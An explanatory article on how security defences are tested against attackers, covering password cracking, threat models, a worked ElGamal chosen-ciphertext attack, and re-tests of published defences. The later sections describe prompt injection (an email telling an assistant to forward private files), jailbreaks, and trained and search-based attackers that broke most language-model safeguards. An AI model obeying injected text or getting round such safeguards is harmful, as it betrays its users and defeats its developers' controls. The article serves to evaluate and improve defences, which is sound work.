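# Testing security systems with strong attackers: how attackers are benchmarked and what a passed test shows

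## What does it mean to test a security system with an attacker?

Adversarial testing means judging a security system, called the defence, by trying to break it. The attacker, which can be a person, an algorithm or an AI model, works under agreed rules, and the testers record how often its attempts succeed. Cryptographers test ciphers this way, researchers test passwords, and AI developers, who usually call it red teaming, test the safeguards on their models. A low success rate may mean that the defence is strong or that the attacker was weak, and much of the field's method is designed to distinguish the two.

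### A guessing program and a stolen database

Passwords are the most familiar case. A well-run website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is quick to compute and impractical to reverse. At login, the site hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the database therefore has to guess passwords, hashing each guess and checking for a match. Defenders slow this down by adding a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. *Evaluating Argon2 Adoption and Effectiveness in Real-World Software* (2025) explains that salting forces the attacker to attack each hash individually.

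Researchers measure the strength of passwords by running the kind of guessing program a thief would use. In *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability*, Ur, Segreti and colleagues (2015) call the number of guesses a program needs to reach a password the password's guess number. The program stops after a set number of guesses, and any password it hasn't reached by then is recorded as "not guessed". That result applies only to that program, with its training data and guess limit, and a different program might have guessed the password early. To see how much this matters, Ur and colleagues hired a password-recovery firm and compared its results with those of four automated approaches. In the default settings that researchers commonly used, the automated tools made passwords look safer than they were.

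What a test shows also depends heavily on how many guesses the attacker gets. According to Ur and colleagues, an attacker who has stolen a database hashed with a fast function such as MD5 can make 10^14 guesses within hours; functions such as bcrypt make each guess take more computation. *MoPE* (2025), a paper on password-guessing models, gives 10^12 guesses as a typical offline budget. An attacker at a login page gets far fewer because the site counts failed attempts. *Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), a standard from the US agency NIST, requires login systems to limit them. The security researcher Joseph Bonneau, whose figures the Argon2 paper reports, calculated that cracking half the passwords in several leaked collections takes between 2^19.8 and 2^21.6 guesses, or roughly 0.9 to 3.2 million. Whether those passwords are secure depends on the attacker,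 since a thief with fast hashes can make that many guesses in well under a second, while nobody can make that many at a login page with a working limit.

### The threat model

The threat model sets the rules for the test by specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. The password thief wants to recover as many passwords as possible, knows the hash function and how people tend to choose passwords, has the database, and can make perhaps 10^12 guesses. The budget can also be measured in money, queries or computing time.

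Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing machine-learning defences, treat the threat model as part of the defence. They argue that without one, a security claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with no restrictions could rewrite a classifier's internal parameters, and no defence against doctored images would survive that. Testers must also stay within the threat model. If a defence is claimed to withstand image changes up to a certain size on one measure, an attack whose changes are small only on another measure may be useful, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as a break.

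Security papers also use the phrase "adversary model", in two senses. Often it means the specification just described, a statement of what an attacker may know and do. In work on AI it can also mean a machine-learning model that plays the attacker. For example, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose attacks on a defended system, scored each proposal by how the system responded, and updated the attacking model's weights so that later attempts would score higher. One experiment can involve both senses, as when a specification limits how many queries an attacking model may send. From here on, "threat model" means the specification, and "attacker" means whatever carries out the attack, whether a human, a guessing program or an AI model.

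### One successful attack, or none at all

It takes one example to show that a defence is broken. A researcher produces a recovered password, and anybody can hash it and check. In logical terms a break is an existence claim, while "secure" is a universal claim. If A is the set of attacks that the threat model permits, then:

- broken: there is some attack a in A that succeeds;
- secure: for every attack a in A, a fails.

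A test tries some of the attacks in A. One success proves that an attack in A works, but even a thousand failures don't prove that none does, because A is nearly always too large to test in full. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works.

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that people can observe that something is insecure by watching it fail, but no observation establishes that it is secure. He mentions having used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Only about 309 million such passwords exist, so the thief with fast hashes could try them all in a second or so. The fifteen years without incident are equally consistent with a password that nobody can guess and one that nobody has seriously tried to guess.

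Running many random trials does little to expose a rare failure. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion times. A tester who runs it on a million random choices has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail. The reason to use an attacker is that an attacker searches for the failure instead of relying on chance to find it.

A mathematical proof can cover every attack in a set at once, but only for the properties and assumptions it states. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines. Its developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof, including a proof that it kept information confidential under a stated policy. Four years later, the Spectre attack showed that an attacker could infer secrets from small differences in how long the processor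 took. This does not refute the proof, which did not cover timing.

### Why the attacker gets to know the design

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. In *La cryptographie militaire*, published in January 1883, Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without trouble. Only the key stays secret, and the third requirement was that the correspondents can change it at will. Claude Shannon, who later gave the study of ciphers a theoretical basis, put the principle bluntly as "the enemy knows the system". In the modern wording given by Petitcolas (2023) in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, security must lie in the choice of keys only, and everything else counts as public knowledge.

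Kerckhoffs's reason was that when an army uses a cipher widely, many people hold its tables, codebooks and devices. If the cipher depends on keeping those secret, any battle one of these people takes part in could compromise it, even if every clerk is loyal. He also recalls a Spaniard who stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet during Napoleon's war in Spain and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. Petitcolas concludes more generally that every secret is a point where a system could break, so a designer should keep secrets few and easy to replace. An army can replace a key far more easily than a cipher.

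Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. A defender may still keep something secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random values that the system draws anew on each run meet both conditions, but a single fixed random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A tester who never reads how a defence works therefore simulates a less informed attacker than the defender should plan for.

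### Attacks on AI systems

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), mentions stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed-limit signs. The usual formal definition takes a classifier f and an input x with correct label y. An altered input x′ counts as adversarial if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y, where D measures how different the two inputs are and ε is the largest difference allowed. For images, one familiar rule lets the attacker shift each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of the brightness scale. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), cites this rule as an example of a simple threat model.

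Language models face other attacks, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in text that the model reads while working for someone else. Suppose an assistant is summarising its owner's inbox, and one email contains instructions to forward private files to a stranger. The injection succeeds if the assistant follows them as though the owner had typed them. Nasr and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user acts against the developer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider acts against the user. Usage varies, and Vassilev and colleagues also recognise a "direct" prompt injection that the user carries out.

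### Keeping score

For classifiers, the usual score is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attacker has altered them within the rules. If a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly before the attack and 420 after it, its ordinary accuracy is 95% and its measured robust accuracy is 42%. The 42% is an upper estimate, because an image counts as robust only if no permitted alteration fools the classifier, and the attacker may have missed one that would.

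Attack success rate is the share of attack goals the attacker achieves within a stated number of tries per goal. In the same example, the attacker caused the classifier to get 530 of the 950 images it had originally classified correctly wrong, a success rate of 56%. A tester who also counted the 50 images the classifier got wrong from the start would report 58%, so testers need to state which convention they use. The number of tries matters far more. If each try at a forbidden request had an independent 5% chance of working, the success rate would be about 5% with one try per request and about 40% with ten, even though the attacker and the defence were the same.

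The tester also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Comparing two labels is enough for an image classifier, but a language model's answers need a judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, to decide whether they are harmful. Rando and colleagues describe several ways model judges go wrong. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. A strong attack can fool the judge as well as the target, and is then recorded as a failure. And a defence that filters its outputs with the same model that judges them will score perfectly, because it blocks every answer the judge would call harmful. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand to make sure they were not exploiting flaws in the scoring.

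### What the attacker sees, and when the attack takes shape

An attacker with white-box access, such as a researcher who has downloaded a model's weights, can see the system's internals. For a neural network, these include its parameters and its gradients, which show how the output would shift if the input changed a little. An attacker with black-box access, such as a customer typing into a chatbot, sees only outputs. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box attackers into those who see the scores a model assigns to each possible output and those who see only the finished text. White-box access goes further than Kerckhoffs's principle, under which the attacker knows the design but the defender keeps a key secret. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box access is a very strong assumption, but justify it as a way of testing against the worst case.

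A static attack set is a fixed list of attacks collected before the defence was built or tested. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or tunes against the particular defence under test. For example, one password policy that Ur and colleagues studied rejected any password that, without its digits and symbols, appeared in a certain cracking wordlist. A static attack that added digits and symbols to words from that list would crack nothing, even if the passwords people chose instead were weak. An adaptive attacker would read the policy and study what people choose when a site rejects their first password. Nasr and colleagues complain that tests of language-model defences now commonly reuse old jailbreak and injection prompts, which worked against some earlier model. An attacker can adapt even without white-box access, by using the system's replies to adjust each new attempt.

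### The two jobs of a baseline attacker

Testers use a baseline attacker, or reference attacker, in two ways. The first is to set a minimum standard for defences. Carlini and colleagues hold that withstanding non-adaptive attacks is necessary but not sufficient, so a defence fails if a standard attack within its threat model breaks it, and if it survives, it should then face a harder test. For a password policy, the baseline might be a properly configured off-the-shelf cracking tool.

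A new attacker also has to beat the baseline by cracking more of the same passwords with the same number of guesses. Ur and colleagues used this kind of comparison to test the standard tools against the professionals. The professionals outperformed each automated tool on its own, though often only after billions or trillions of guesses. When the researchers ran several well-configured tools and credited each password to whichever tool guessed it first, the combined result came close to the professionals' performance.

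## What makes one attacker stronger, and why is the test then stricter?

One attacker can be stronger than another in permission or in skill. An attacker has more permission if the threat model lets it see the system's internals, get answers to its questions, or make, say, ten times as many queries. For example, a thief with a stolen password database has more permission than someone typing guesses into a login page. An attacker has more skill if it achieves more under the same rules, as the password-recovery professionals did when they beat each of the standard cracking tools.

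Giving an attacker extra permissions makes it at least as strong against every defence, because it can still do everything it could do before. Attackers that differ in skill can't be ranked this way, because a technique that succeeds against one defence may fail against another.

### More permission: the chosen-ciphertext attacker

Cryptographers define an attacker's permissions precisely. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key decrypts it. *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters* (Shoup, 1998) describes the security of such a scheme as a game. The attacker gets the public key and picks two messages. The defender secretly flips a coin to choose one, encrypts it, and gives the attacker the result, called the challenge. The attacker then guesses which message it contains. Blind guessing is right half the time,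 and the scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does significantly better.

This is the game for a chosen-plaintext attack, so called because an attacker who holds the public key can encrypt any text it chooses. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can also submit ciphertexts it chooses and read their decryptions, both before and after it receives the challenge. The only ciphertext it can't submit is the challenge itself.

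The ElGamal scheme, which Taher Elgamal published in 1985, shows how much difference that permission can make. In Shoup's version everybody shares a large prime p, where p = 2q + 1 for another prime q, and a number g whose powers form a set G of exactly q numbers. All arithmetic is modulo p, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. The recipient chooses a secret number z and publishes h = g^z. To encrypt a message m from G, the sender picks a random number r and sends the pair (u, e), where

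- u = g^r
- e = h^r · m

The factor h^r masks the message m. The recipient computes this factor as u^z = g^(rz) = h^r, then divides e by it to get m.

Suppose an attacker holds the challenge (u, e) and doubles the second number. Since 2e = h^r · 2m, the pair (u, 2e) is a correct encryption of 2m. This pair differs from the challenge, so the attacker may submit it for decryption. The attacker gets back 2m and halves it to recover the message m.

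For example, take p = 23, q = 11 and g = 3, with all arithmetic below modulo 23. The secret is z = 5, so h = 3^5 = 13. The message is 6 and the sender's random number is 4, so u = 3^4 = 12, the mask is 13^4 = 18, and e = 18 × 6 = 16. The attacker sees (12, 16), doubles 16 to get 9, and submits (12, 9). The recipient rebuilds the mask, 18, divides 9 by it, and returns 12, since 18 × 12 = 9. The attacker halves 12 to recover the message, 6, without learning the secret, the random number or the mask.

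Doubling works if 2 belongs to G, as it does in this example. Galbraith (2012), in *The Diffie-Hellman Problem and Cryptographic Applications*, multiplies by g instead, which always works. Boldyreva's lecture slides, *Public-key encryption*, also multiply by g, and their attacker is certain to win the game after one decryption request, whatever the key size.

Galbraith shows that the same scheme, ElGamal with messages from G, is secure against chosen-plaintext attack if and only if the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem is hard. In that problem, a solver sees g^x, g^y and a third element of G, and has to decide whether the third is g^(xy) or a random element. An attacker who suspects that the message is m0 can divide e by m0, but then has to decide whether the result is the mask, which means solving the Diffie-Hellman problem. An attacker who can have one other ciphertext decrypted no longer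 needs to solve it.

A scheme that withstands chosen-ciphertext attackers also withstands chosen-plaintext attackers, since an attacker who may request decryptions need not request any. The reverse does not hold, because ElGamal encryption withstands chosen-plaintext attackers but not chosen-ciphertext attackers. Carlini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to machine learning, where robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the other way round.

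Security requirements can't always be ranked by strictness, even when they are defined exactly. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) adds an intermediate "lunchtime" attacker, who can request decryptions only until the challenge arrives. The paper combines each of the three kinds of attacker with two goals, learning something about the message and turning its ciphertext into the ciphertext of a related message, as the doubling trick does. For each pair of the six resulting requirements, the researchers either proved that meeting one means meeting the other, or constructed a scheme that meets one and fails the other. A scheme that keeps messages private from the full chosen-ciphertext attacker meets all six. But a scheme that keeps messages private from a lunchtime attacker may still let a chosen-plaintext attacker tamper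 with them, and a scheme that prevents that tampering may not keep messages private from a lunchtime attacker, so neither of these two requirements is stricter than the other.

A chosen-ciphertext attacker can have the victim decrypt anything except the target ciphertext. Bellare and colleagues agree that this model looks artificial if taken too literally, but a real attacker can manage with much less. Shoup recounts how Daniel Bleichenbacher broke the encryption in SSL, the protocol that then protected web traffic, using only the server's error codes, which revealed whether a submitted ciphertext decrypted to something in the proper format. Decrypting one message took between 300,000 and two million submissions. Defending against the stronger attacker adds moderate overhead. According to Shoup, the Cramer-Shoup scheme, which has a proof of chosen-ciphertext security, takes about twice as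 much computing time as ElGamal and produces ciphertexts about twice as long.

### More skill under the same rules

ElGamal also shows how attackers can differ in skill. Suppose a careless designer lets the message be any number from 1 to p − 1 instead of restricting it to G. One attacker in the chosen-plaintext game could try to compute the secret z from the public key, which is infeasible for a large p by any known ordinary method. Another attacker, with the same public key and the same challenge, could check whether e is a square modulo p, which is quick. The mask is always a square, because every element of G is one, so e is a square exactly when the message is. An attacker who picks one square and one non-square as its two messages therefore wins every time.

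If the designer then restricts messages to G, every message is a square and the check gives the attacker no information. The same attacker's success rate drops from 100% to 50%, so an attacker's skill has to be stated relative to a defence.

How well an attack on an image classifier works also depends on the defence. The standard white-box attacks follow the gradient, changing the image step by step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. This works well on an ordinary network, but some defences, by design or by accident, leave the gradient close to zero or pointing in useless directions, which researchers call gradient masking. Small changes to the image may still fool the classifier, but an attack that follows the gradient won't find them.

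Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used SPSA, a method that does not need the gradient. It shifts every pixel slightly up or down at random, makes the opposite shifts in a second copy, and compares the classifier's scores on the two copies. Averaging many such comparisons gives an estimate of the most damaging direction. On an ordinary classifier, SPSA is a slow way to estimate what the gradient gives directly, but it cut the accuracy of several published defences to near zero. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that the most common kind of classifier to defeat gradient-free attacks was one that randomises its answers. They concluded that no attack is strongest against every model, because each relies on assumptions about the model. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark for gradient-based attacks, accordingly runs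 each attack against a varied collection of robust and non-robust models.

The access an attacker is given therefore sets only an upper limit on what it can achieve. A gradient attack needs white-box access and SPSA needs only the classifier's scores, but SPSA may break more images on a classifier that masks its gradients. White-box robustness still implies black-box robustness, because it means resisting every attack that white-box access permits, including SPSA. A tester who runs only the gradient attack hasn't tested for white-box robustness in full.

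*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) divides an attacker's skill into inventing the right techniques and tuning the attack's settings. It studies attackers who submit images and see only the resulting label, while a detector looks for suspicious runs of similar queries. The attacker can tune settings such as how far the attack moves at each step. It can also add techniques, such as rotating or shifting each image before submitting it, so that the detector no longer recognises the run. Each new technique then has to be tuned as well. A tester who neglects either part will overestimate the defence. Both parts count as skill because the attacker was always allowed to submit a rotated image.

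### Why the stricter test gives the lower score

We can use sets to work out how a stronger attacker affects the score. Suppose we test a classifier on a fixed list of inputs with a set of attacks S. An input is robust to S if no attack in S makes the classifier mislabel it. The robust accuracy measured with S, written R(S), is the share of inputs that are robust to S.

Suppose that every attack in A is also in B. An input that is robust to B has withstood everything in B, and therefore everything in A. So the inputs robust to B are all among the inputs robust to A, and R(B) ≤ R(A). Now let T be the set of all attacks that the threat model permits. Both A and B lie inside T, so the same step gives

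R(T) ≤ R(B) ≤ R(A).

R(T) is the true worst-case robust accuracy. A measured score cannot fall below R(T) if the attacks stay within the threat model and the judge counts no false successes.

Testers can rarely compute R(T) directly. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If the attacker may change each value by up to 8 steps in either direction, there are up to 17^3072 permitted versions, a number with almost 3,800 digits. An attacker cannot try them all, so its skill lies in choosing which ones to try.

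Uesato and colleagues state the same relation in terms of loss, a number that measures how wrong a classifier's output is. They call the average loss under the worst permitted alterations the adversarial risk. The average loss measured with any particular attacker can't exceed this risk, and they call the shortfall the defence's "obscurity" to that attacker. For robust accuracy, the corresponding gap is R(A) − R(T).

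The error from a weak attacker always makes the defence look stronger than it is, and testing a million images instead of a thousand would not reduce it. Ordinary sampling error, such as the error in measuring plain accuracy on 1,000 random images, can make the result too high or too low, and it shrinks with more images.

The inequality holds for the attacks a tester has tried and for the complete sets that two threat models permit, but not necessarily for two runs of a search program. If the attacker may change each pixel by up to 16 steps instead of 8, the true robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same. But a program with the larger allowance may search in different places and miss an attack it found with the smaller one, so the measured score can rise. Carlini and colleagues treat such a rise as a likely sign that the attack is flawed.

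### Two attacks that break different inputs

Suppose a classifier labels 100 inputs correctly before any attack. Attack X makes it mislabel 20 of them, and attack Y makes it mislabel 35, including 15 that X also caused it to mislabel. Robust accuracy is 80% under X and 65% under Y, so Y looks like the stronger attack.

X nevertheless broke 5 inputs that Y missed, while Y broke 20 that X missed. Together the two attacks broke 20 + 35 − 15 = 40 inputs, so the pooled robust accuracy is 60%. Y broke more inputs in total, but it would rank above X input by input only if it had also broken every input that X broke. When each attack breaks inputs that the other misses, which one is better depends on the input, and a tester who drops X will report the 5 inputs that only X broke as robust.

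Pooling can never make the test less strict. The combined set contains every attack in X and Y, so by the inequality R(X ∪ Y) is no higher than R(X) or R(Y). How much lower it is depends on how much the two lists of successes overlap. The pooled score would have been 65% if all 20 of X's successes had also been on Y's list, and 45% if the lists had shared none.

To pool attacks correctly, a tester has to combine their results for each input before averaging. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring an input 1 if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack and 0 otherwise, then averaging the scores over all inputs. In the example that gives 60%, whereas averaging each attack's results first and picking the lowest average gives 65%. The earlier password study used the same idea when it credited each password to whichever tool guessed it first.

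The gain from adding another attack is the number of inputs that it alone breaks, so near-copies of an attack add little. Carlini and colleagues give the example of two popular gradient attacks that are nearly identical, except that one starts from a random point. They also concede that the best single attack often breaks almost as many inputs as all the attacks combined, though a tester learns this only by running the others.

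Pooling attacks can exceed the attack budget set by the threat model. If each attack used 1,000 queries per input, the pool used 2,000. Under a limit of 1,000, the pooled figure of 60% comes from an attacker that broke the rules, and a fair test would split the 1,000 queries between the two attacks.

### How a weak attacker can rank defences wrongly

A weak attacker can rank defences in the wrong order, because the inequality bounds each defence's score separately and the gap between the measured and true values can differ from one defence to the next. Suppose that defence P has a true robust accuracy of 30% and defence Q has one of 55%. If P happens to disrupt the attack, the test might measure P at 80% and Q at 60%. Both numbers are valid upper bounds, but they wrongly rank P above Q.

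Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) found a reversal of this kind in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, which compares two ways of training language models to ignore prompt injections. Both use pairs of prompts, one clean and one with an injection added, and train the model to treat the two alike. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give the injected prompt the answer it originally gave to the clean one. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model so that its internal activations for the injected prompt, just before it starts to write, are closer to those for the clean one.

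The researchers first tested both defences with three static attack sets. They then trained a separate attacker against each defended model. Each attacker was a small language model that wrote text to append to the data the target was reading. It was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for texts that worked. Each attacker made about 19,200 attempts in training and then got eight tries at each of 108 new examples. The attack success rates on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, were as follows.

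| Test | No defence | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection, static attacks | 41.3% | 4.4% | 29.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, static attacks | 80.3% | 27.6% | 39.3% |
| SEP, static attacks | 73.2% | 14.7% | 21.7% |
| AlpacaFarm, trained attacker, best of eight tries | 100.0% | 57.4% | 37.0% |

BCT looks better than ACT on every static set, and by a wide margin on the first. But the trained attacker broke BCT on 57.4% of the examples and ACT on 37.0%. The 95% confidence intervals, 48.0–66.3% for BCT and 28.5–46.4% for ACT, do not overlap.

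The last row differs from the others in scoring as well as in the attacker's training. The static figures are average success rates over single attempts, while the trained attacker scored a success if any of its eight tries worked. This difference in scoring can reverse the ranking of two defences even if the attacker is no more skilled. For example, on a single try, a defence that fails 10% of the time on every input looks better than one that always fails on 37% of inputs and never on the rest. With eight independent tries, the first defence's failure rate rises to 57%, while the second's stays at 37%. The reversal on GPT-OSS-20B could therefore be partly due to the extra tries as well as the training. Either way, a user who chose BCT because of the static results would have chosen the defence that this attacker broke more often.

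ACT was not clearly the better product. Shah and colleagues also counted the examples on which the model ignored the injection and completed the user's task in at least one of the eight tries. BCT did so on 68.5% of examples and ACT on 39.8%. A model that does nothing useful is hard to hijack, so a low attack success rate should be reported with a measure of usefulness.

GPT-OSS-20B was the only one of the five models on which the order reversed so clearly. On two others, the static sets missed large weaknesses. With Qwen3-8B, static attacks had similar success rates against both defences, at 4% or less, but the trained attacker broke BCT on 94.4% of examples and ACT on 59.3%. With Gemma-4-E4B-it, static attacks succeeded at most about 7% of the time against either defence, but the trained attacker broke both on at least 96% of examples.

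The trained attacker was not always the stronger one, either. In the same paper's jailbreak tests on the small model Qwen3-1.7B, fixed prompts succeeded on 63.2% of requests against the undefended model, and a trained attacker succeeded on all of them. Against the BCT version, the fixed prompts succeeded on 51.0% and the trained attacker on only 36%, although it had up to 40 attempts at each request. This difference is suggestive at most, because the two tests did not use identical sets of requests and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. It is still a good reason to keep static attacks in the pool after building an adaptive one.

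### Certificates: bounds from the other side

Attacks can only lower the estimate of a defence's robustness. To show that robustness is at least some value, a tester needs a proof. For a classifier, such a proof is called a certificate, and it establishes that no permitted alteration of a particular input changes the label. If certificates cover a share C of the inputs, then

C ≤ R(T) ≤ R(A)

for any set of permitted attacks A.

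Most certificates rely on a simplification that can only overestimate the attacker. Uesato and colleagues describe the general idea as relaxing the attacker's problem until it can be solved exactly. In effect, the prover gives the attacker more freedom than the threat model allows, so that the worst case is easy to calculate. Suppose the classifier scores the correct label 2.0 points above the runner-up. If the calculation shows that even this stronger attacker can reduce the lead by at most 1.5 points, no permitted alteration can change the label, and the input is certified. If the calculation gives 2.6 points, the result is undecided, because the input may be vulnerable or the real attacker may be unable to do what the imaginary one can. Security against an attacker with more permission implies security against one with less, which is also why ElGamal's failure was informative in only one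 direction.

In the example with 100 inputs, attacks X and Y broke 40. If certificates covered 45 of the other 60, the true robust accuracy would lie between 45% and 60%, because 15 inputs would remain undecided. A more skilful attack might break some of the 15, and a tighter calculation might certify some. If every input were either broken or certified, the tester would know R(T) exactly for those 100 inputs.

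In practice the interval can be wide. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that provable methods often worked only on networks designed for them, and that verifying even modestly sized networks was often computationally intractable. The best defences without proofs appeared to be orders of magnitude more robust, although that estimate came from attacks and was therefore an upper bound. A certificate also applies only to the inputs it was computed for, so it doesn't cover new images that users upload.

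## What happened when published defences met stronger attackers?

Researchers have repeatedly re-tested published defences with stronger attacks than the original papers used. Most of the defences lost most of their measured robustness, though a few kept it. The early re-tests covered image classifiers, and most since 2025 have covered language models.

### Defences that hid the gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine image-classifier defences that had just been accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness to white-box attackers without proving it. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradient masking caused by a defence's own design. New attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partially, within the threat model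 of each original paper.

A defence can hide the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Brightnesses of 100 and 101 both round to 96, so a tiny change to the pixel doesn't affect the output. The gradient is therefore zero, which gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. But an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 8 steps can raise 100 to 105, which rounds to 112. The classifier then receives a change of 16 steps, more than three times the change the attacker made.

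Athalye and colleagues attacked defences of this kind by running the image through the whole defence as usual, but computing the gradient as if the rounding step left the image unchanged. This makes the gradient slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps the attack still finds an image that fools the classifier.

Other defences made the gradient unreliable by adding randomness. One resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so the gradient for one random version was a poor guide to the next. Its designers had dismissed an attack that allowed for many more random versions as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging the gradient over random versions. A defence called PixelDefend cleaned each image through a long chain of computation, over which a gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Athalye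 and colleagues again replaced the difficult step with a simple approximation when they computed the gradient.

The table gives accuracy under attack for six of the methods. The image collections and permitted alterations differ, so the rows can't be ranked against one another.

| Method | Original paper | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
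| Input transformations, strongest version | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

Plain adversarial training, which is not in the table, kept its score. Its developers trained the classifier on adversarial examples, choosing the weights w that minimise the average, over the training images, of

max L(w, x + δ, y),

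where L is the loss, y is the correct label and δ ranges over the permitted alterations of image x. They approximated the maximum by running a gradient attack during training, so the classifier kept meeting fresh attacks aimed at its current weights. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack and could not refute the developers' claims. More than half the images still fell, so the method had survived the re-test without solving the problem.

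Thermometer encoding shows that a weak attack can make a defence worse, as well as make it look stronger than it is. The method replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, but the attack they trained against worked poorly on the encoding, so the classifier never learned to resist a better one. In the re-test, the combination scored 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The original paper already contained a clue that its attack was weak, since adversarial examples made on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been at least as strong, cut it only to 80%.

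### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Defence papers improved their testing after this. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share including an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Almost all of the original papers had reported adaptive attacks, but the re-testers still got round all thirteen defences. They reduced most of the defended classifiers to the accuracy of a baseline model.

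The attacks described as adaptive in the original papers were often not properly adapted to the defences being tested. Some teams had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had the attacker maximise a score that did not track success, so even a perfect search could end with an image the classifier still labelled correctly. One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, deliberately masked the gradient, two years after the earlier re-test had shown that this gives little protection. It kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image could alter which values were kept and make the output jump.

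Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They read each paper and its code, guessed where the defence might fail, and built an attack around that guess, usually a simpler one than the defence's developers had tried. They contacted the developers of all thirteen defences. One team did not reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single attack would have broken all thirteen, and that adapting an attack to a defence could not be automated.

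### Twelve language-model defences

*The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues released in October 2025 and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, re-tested twelve defences for language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the re-test achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences. The earlier re-tests of defences for image classifiers had produced similar results.

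Nasr and colleagues drew on four families of attack, all of which propose a piece of text, score the system's response, keep the promising attempts and revise them:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internals to decide which words to change. The researchers used them on only one defence, because such attacks are still unreliable on text.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own successes. For each example the attacker ran 32 sessions of five attempts, and it was able to read the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
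- Search has one language model rewrite earlier attempts while another rates them from 1 to 10. It could send the target up to 800 queries per scenario.
- Human testers, more than 500 of them, competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence the researchers chose the attacks that they thought most likely to succeed, so not every attack met every defence.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special symbols to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against these two, the standard static attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. RPO adds an optimised piece of text to block jailbreaks. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time, and the gradient attack 96% of the time.

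Defences that train the model on examples of attacks did no better. Nasr and colleagues broke Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence, on 100% of requests, and StruQ, a prompt-injection defence, in every case they tried. Against MetaSecAlign, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% with static attacks to 96% with search. The researchers liken this to adversarial training for images, which worked only when developers generated new attacks during training.

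Filters put a separate detector around the model. The search attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The attacker could see the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, information an outsider might not have.

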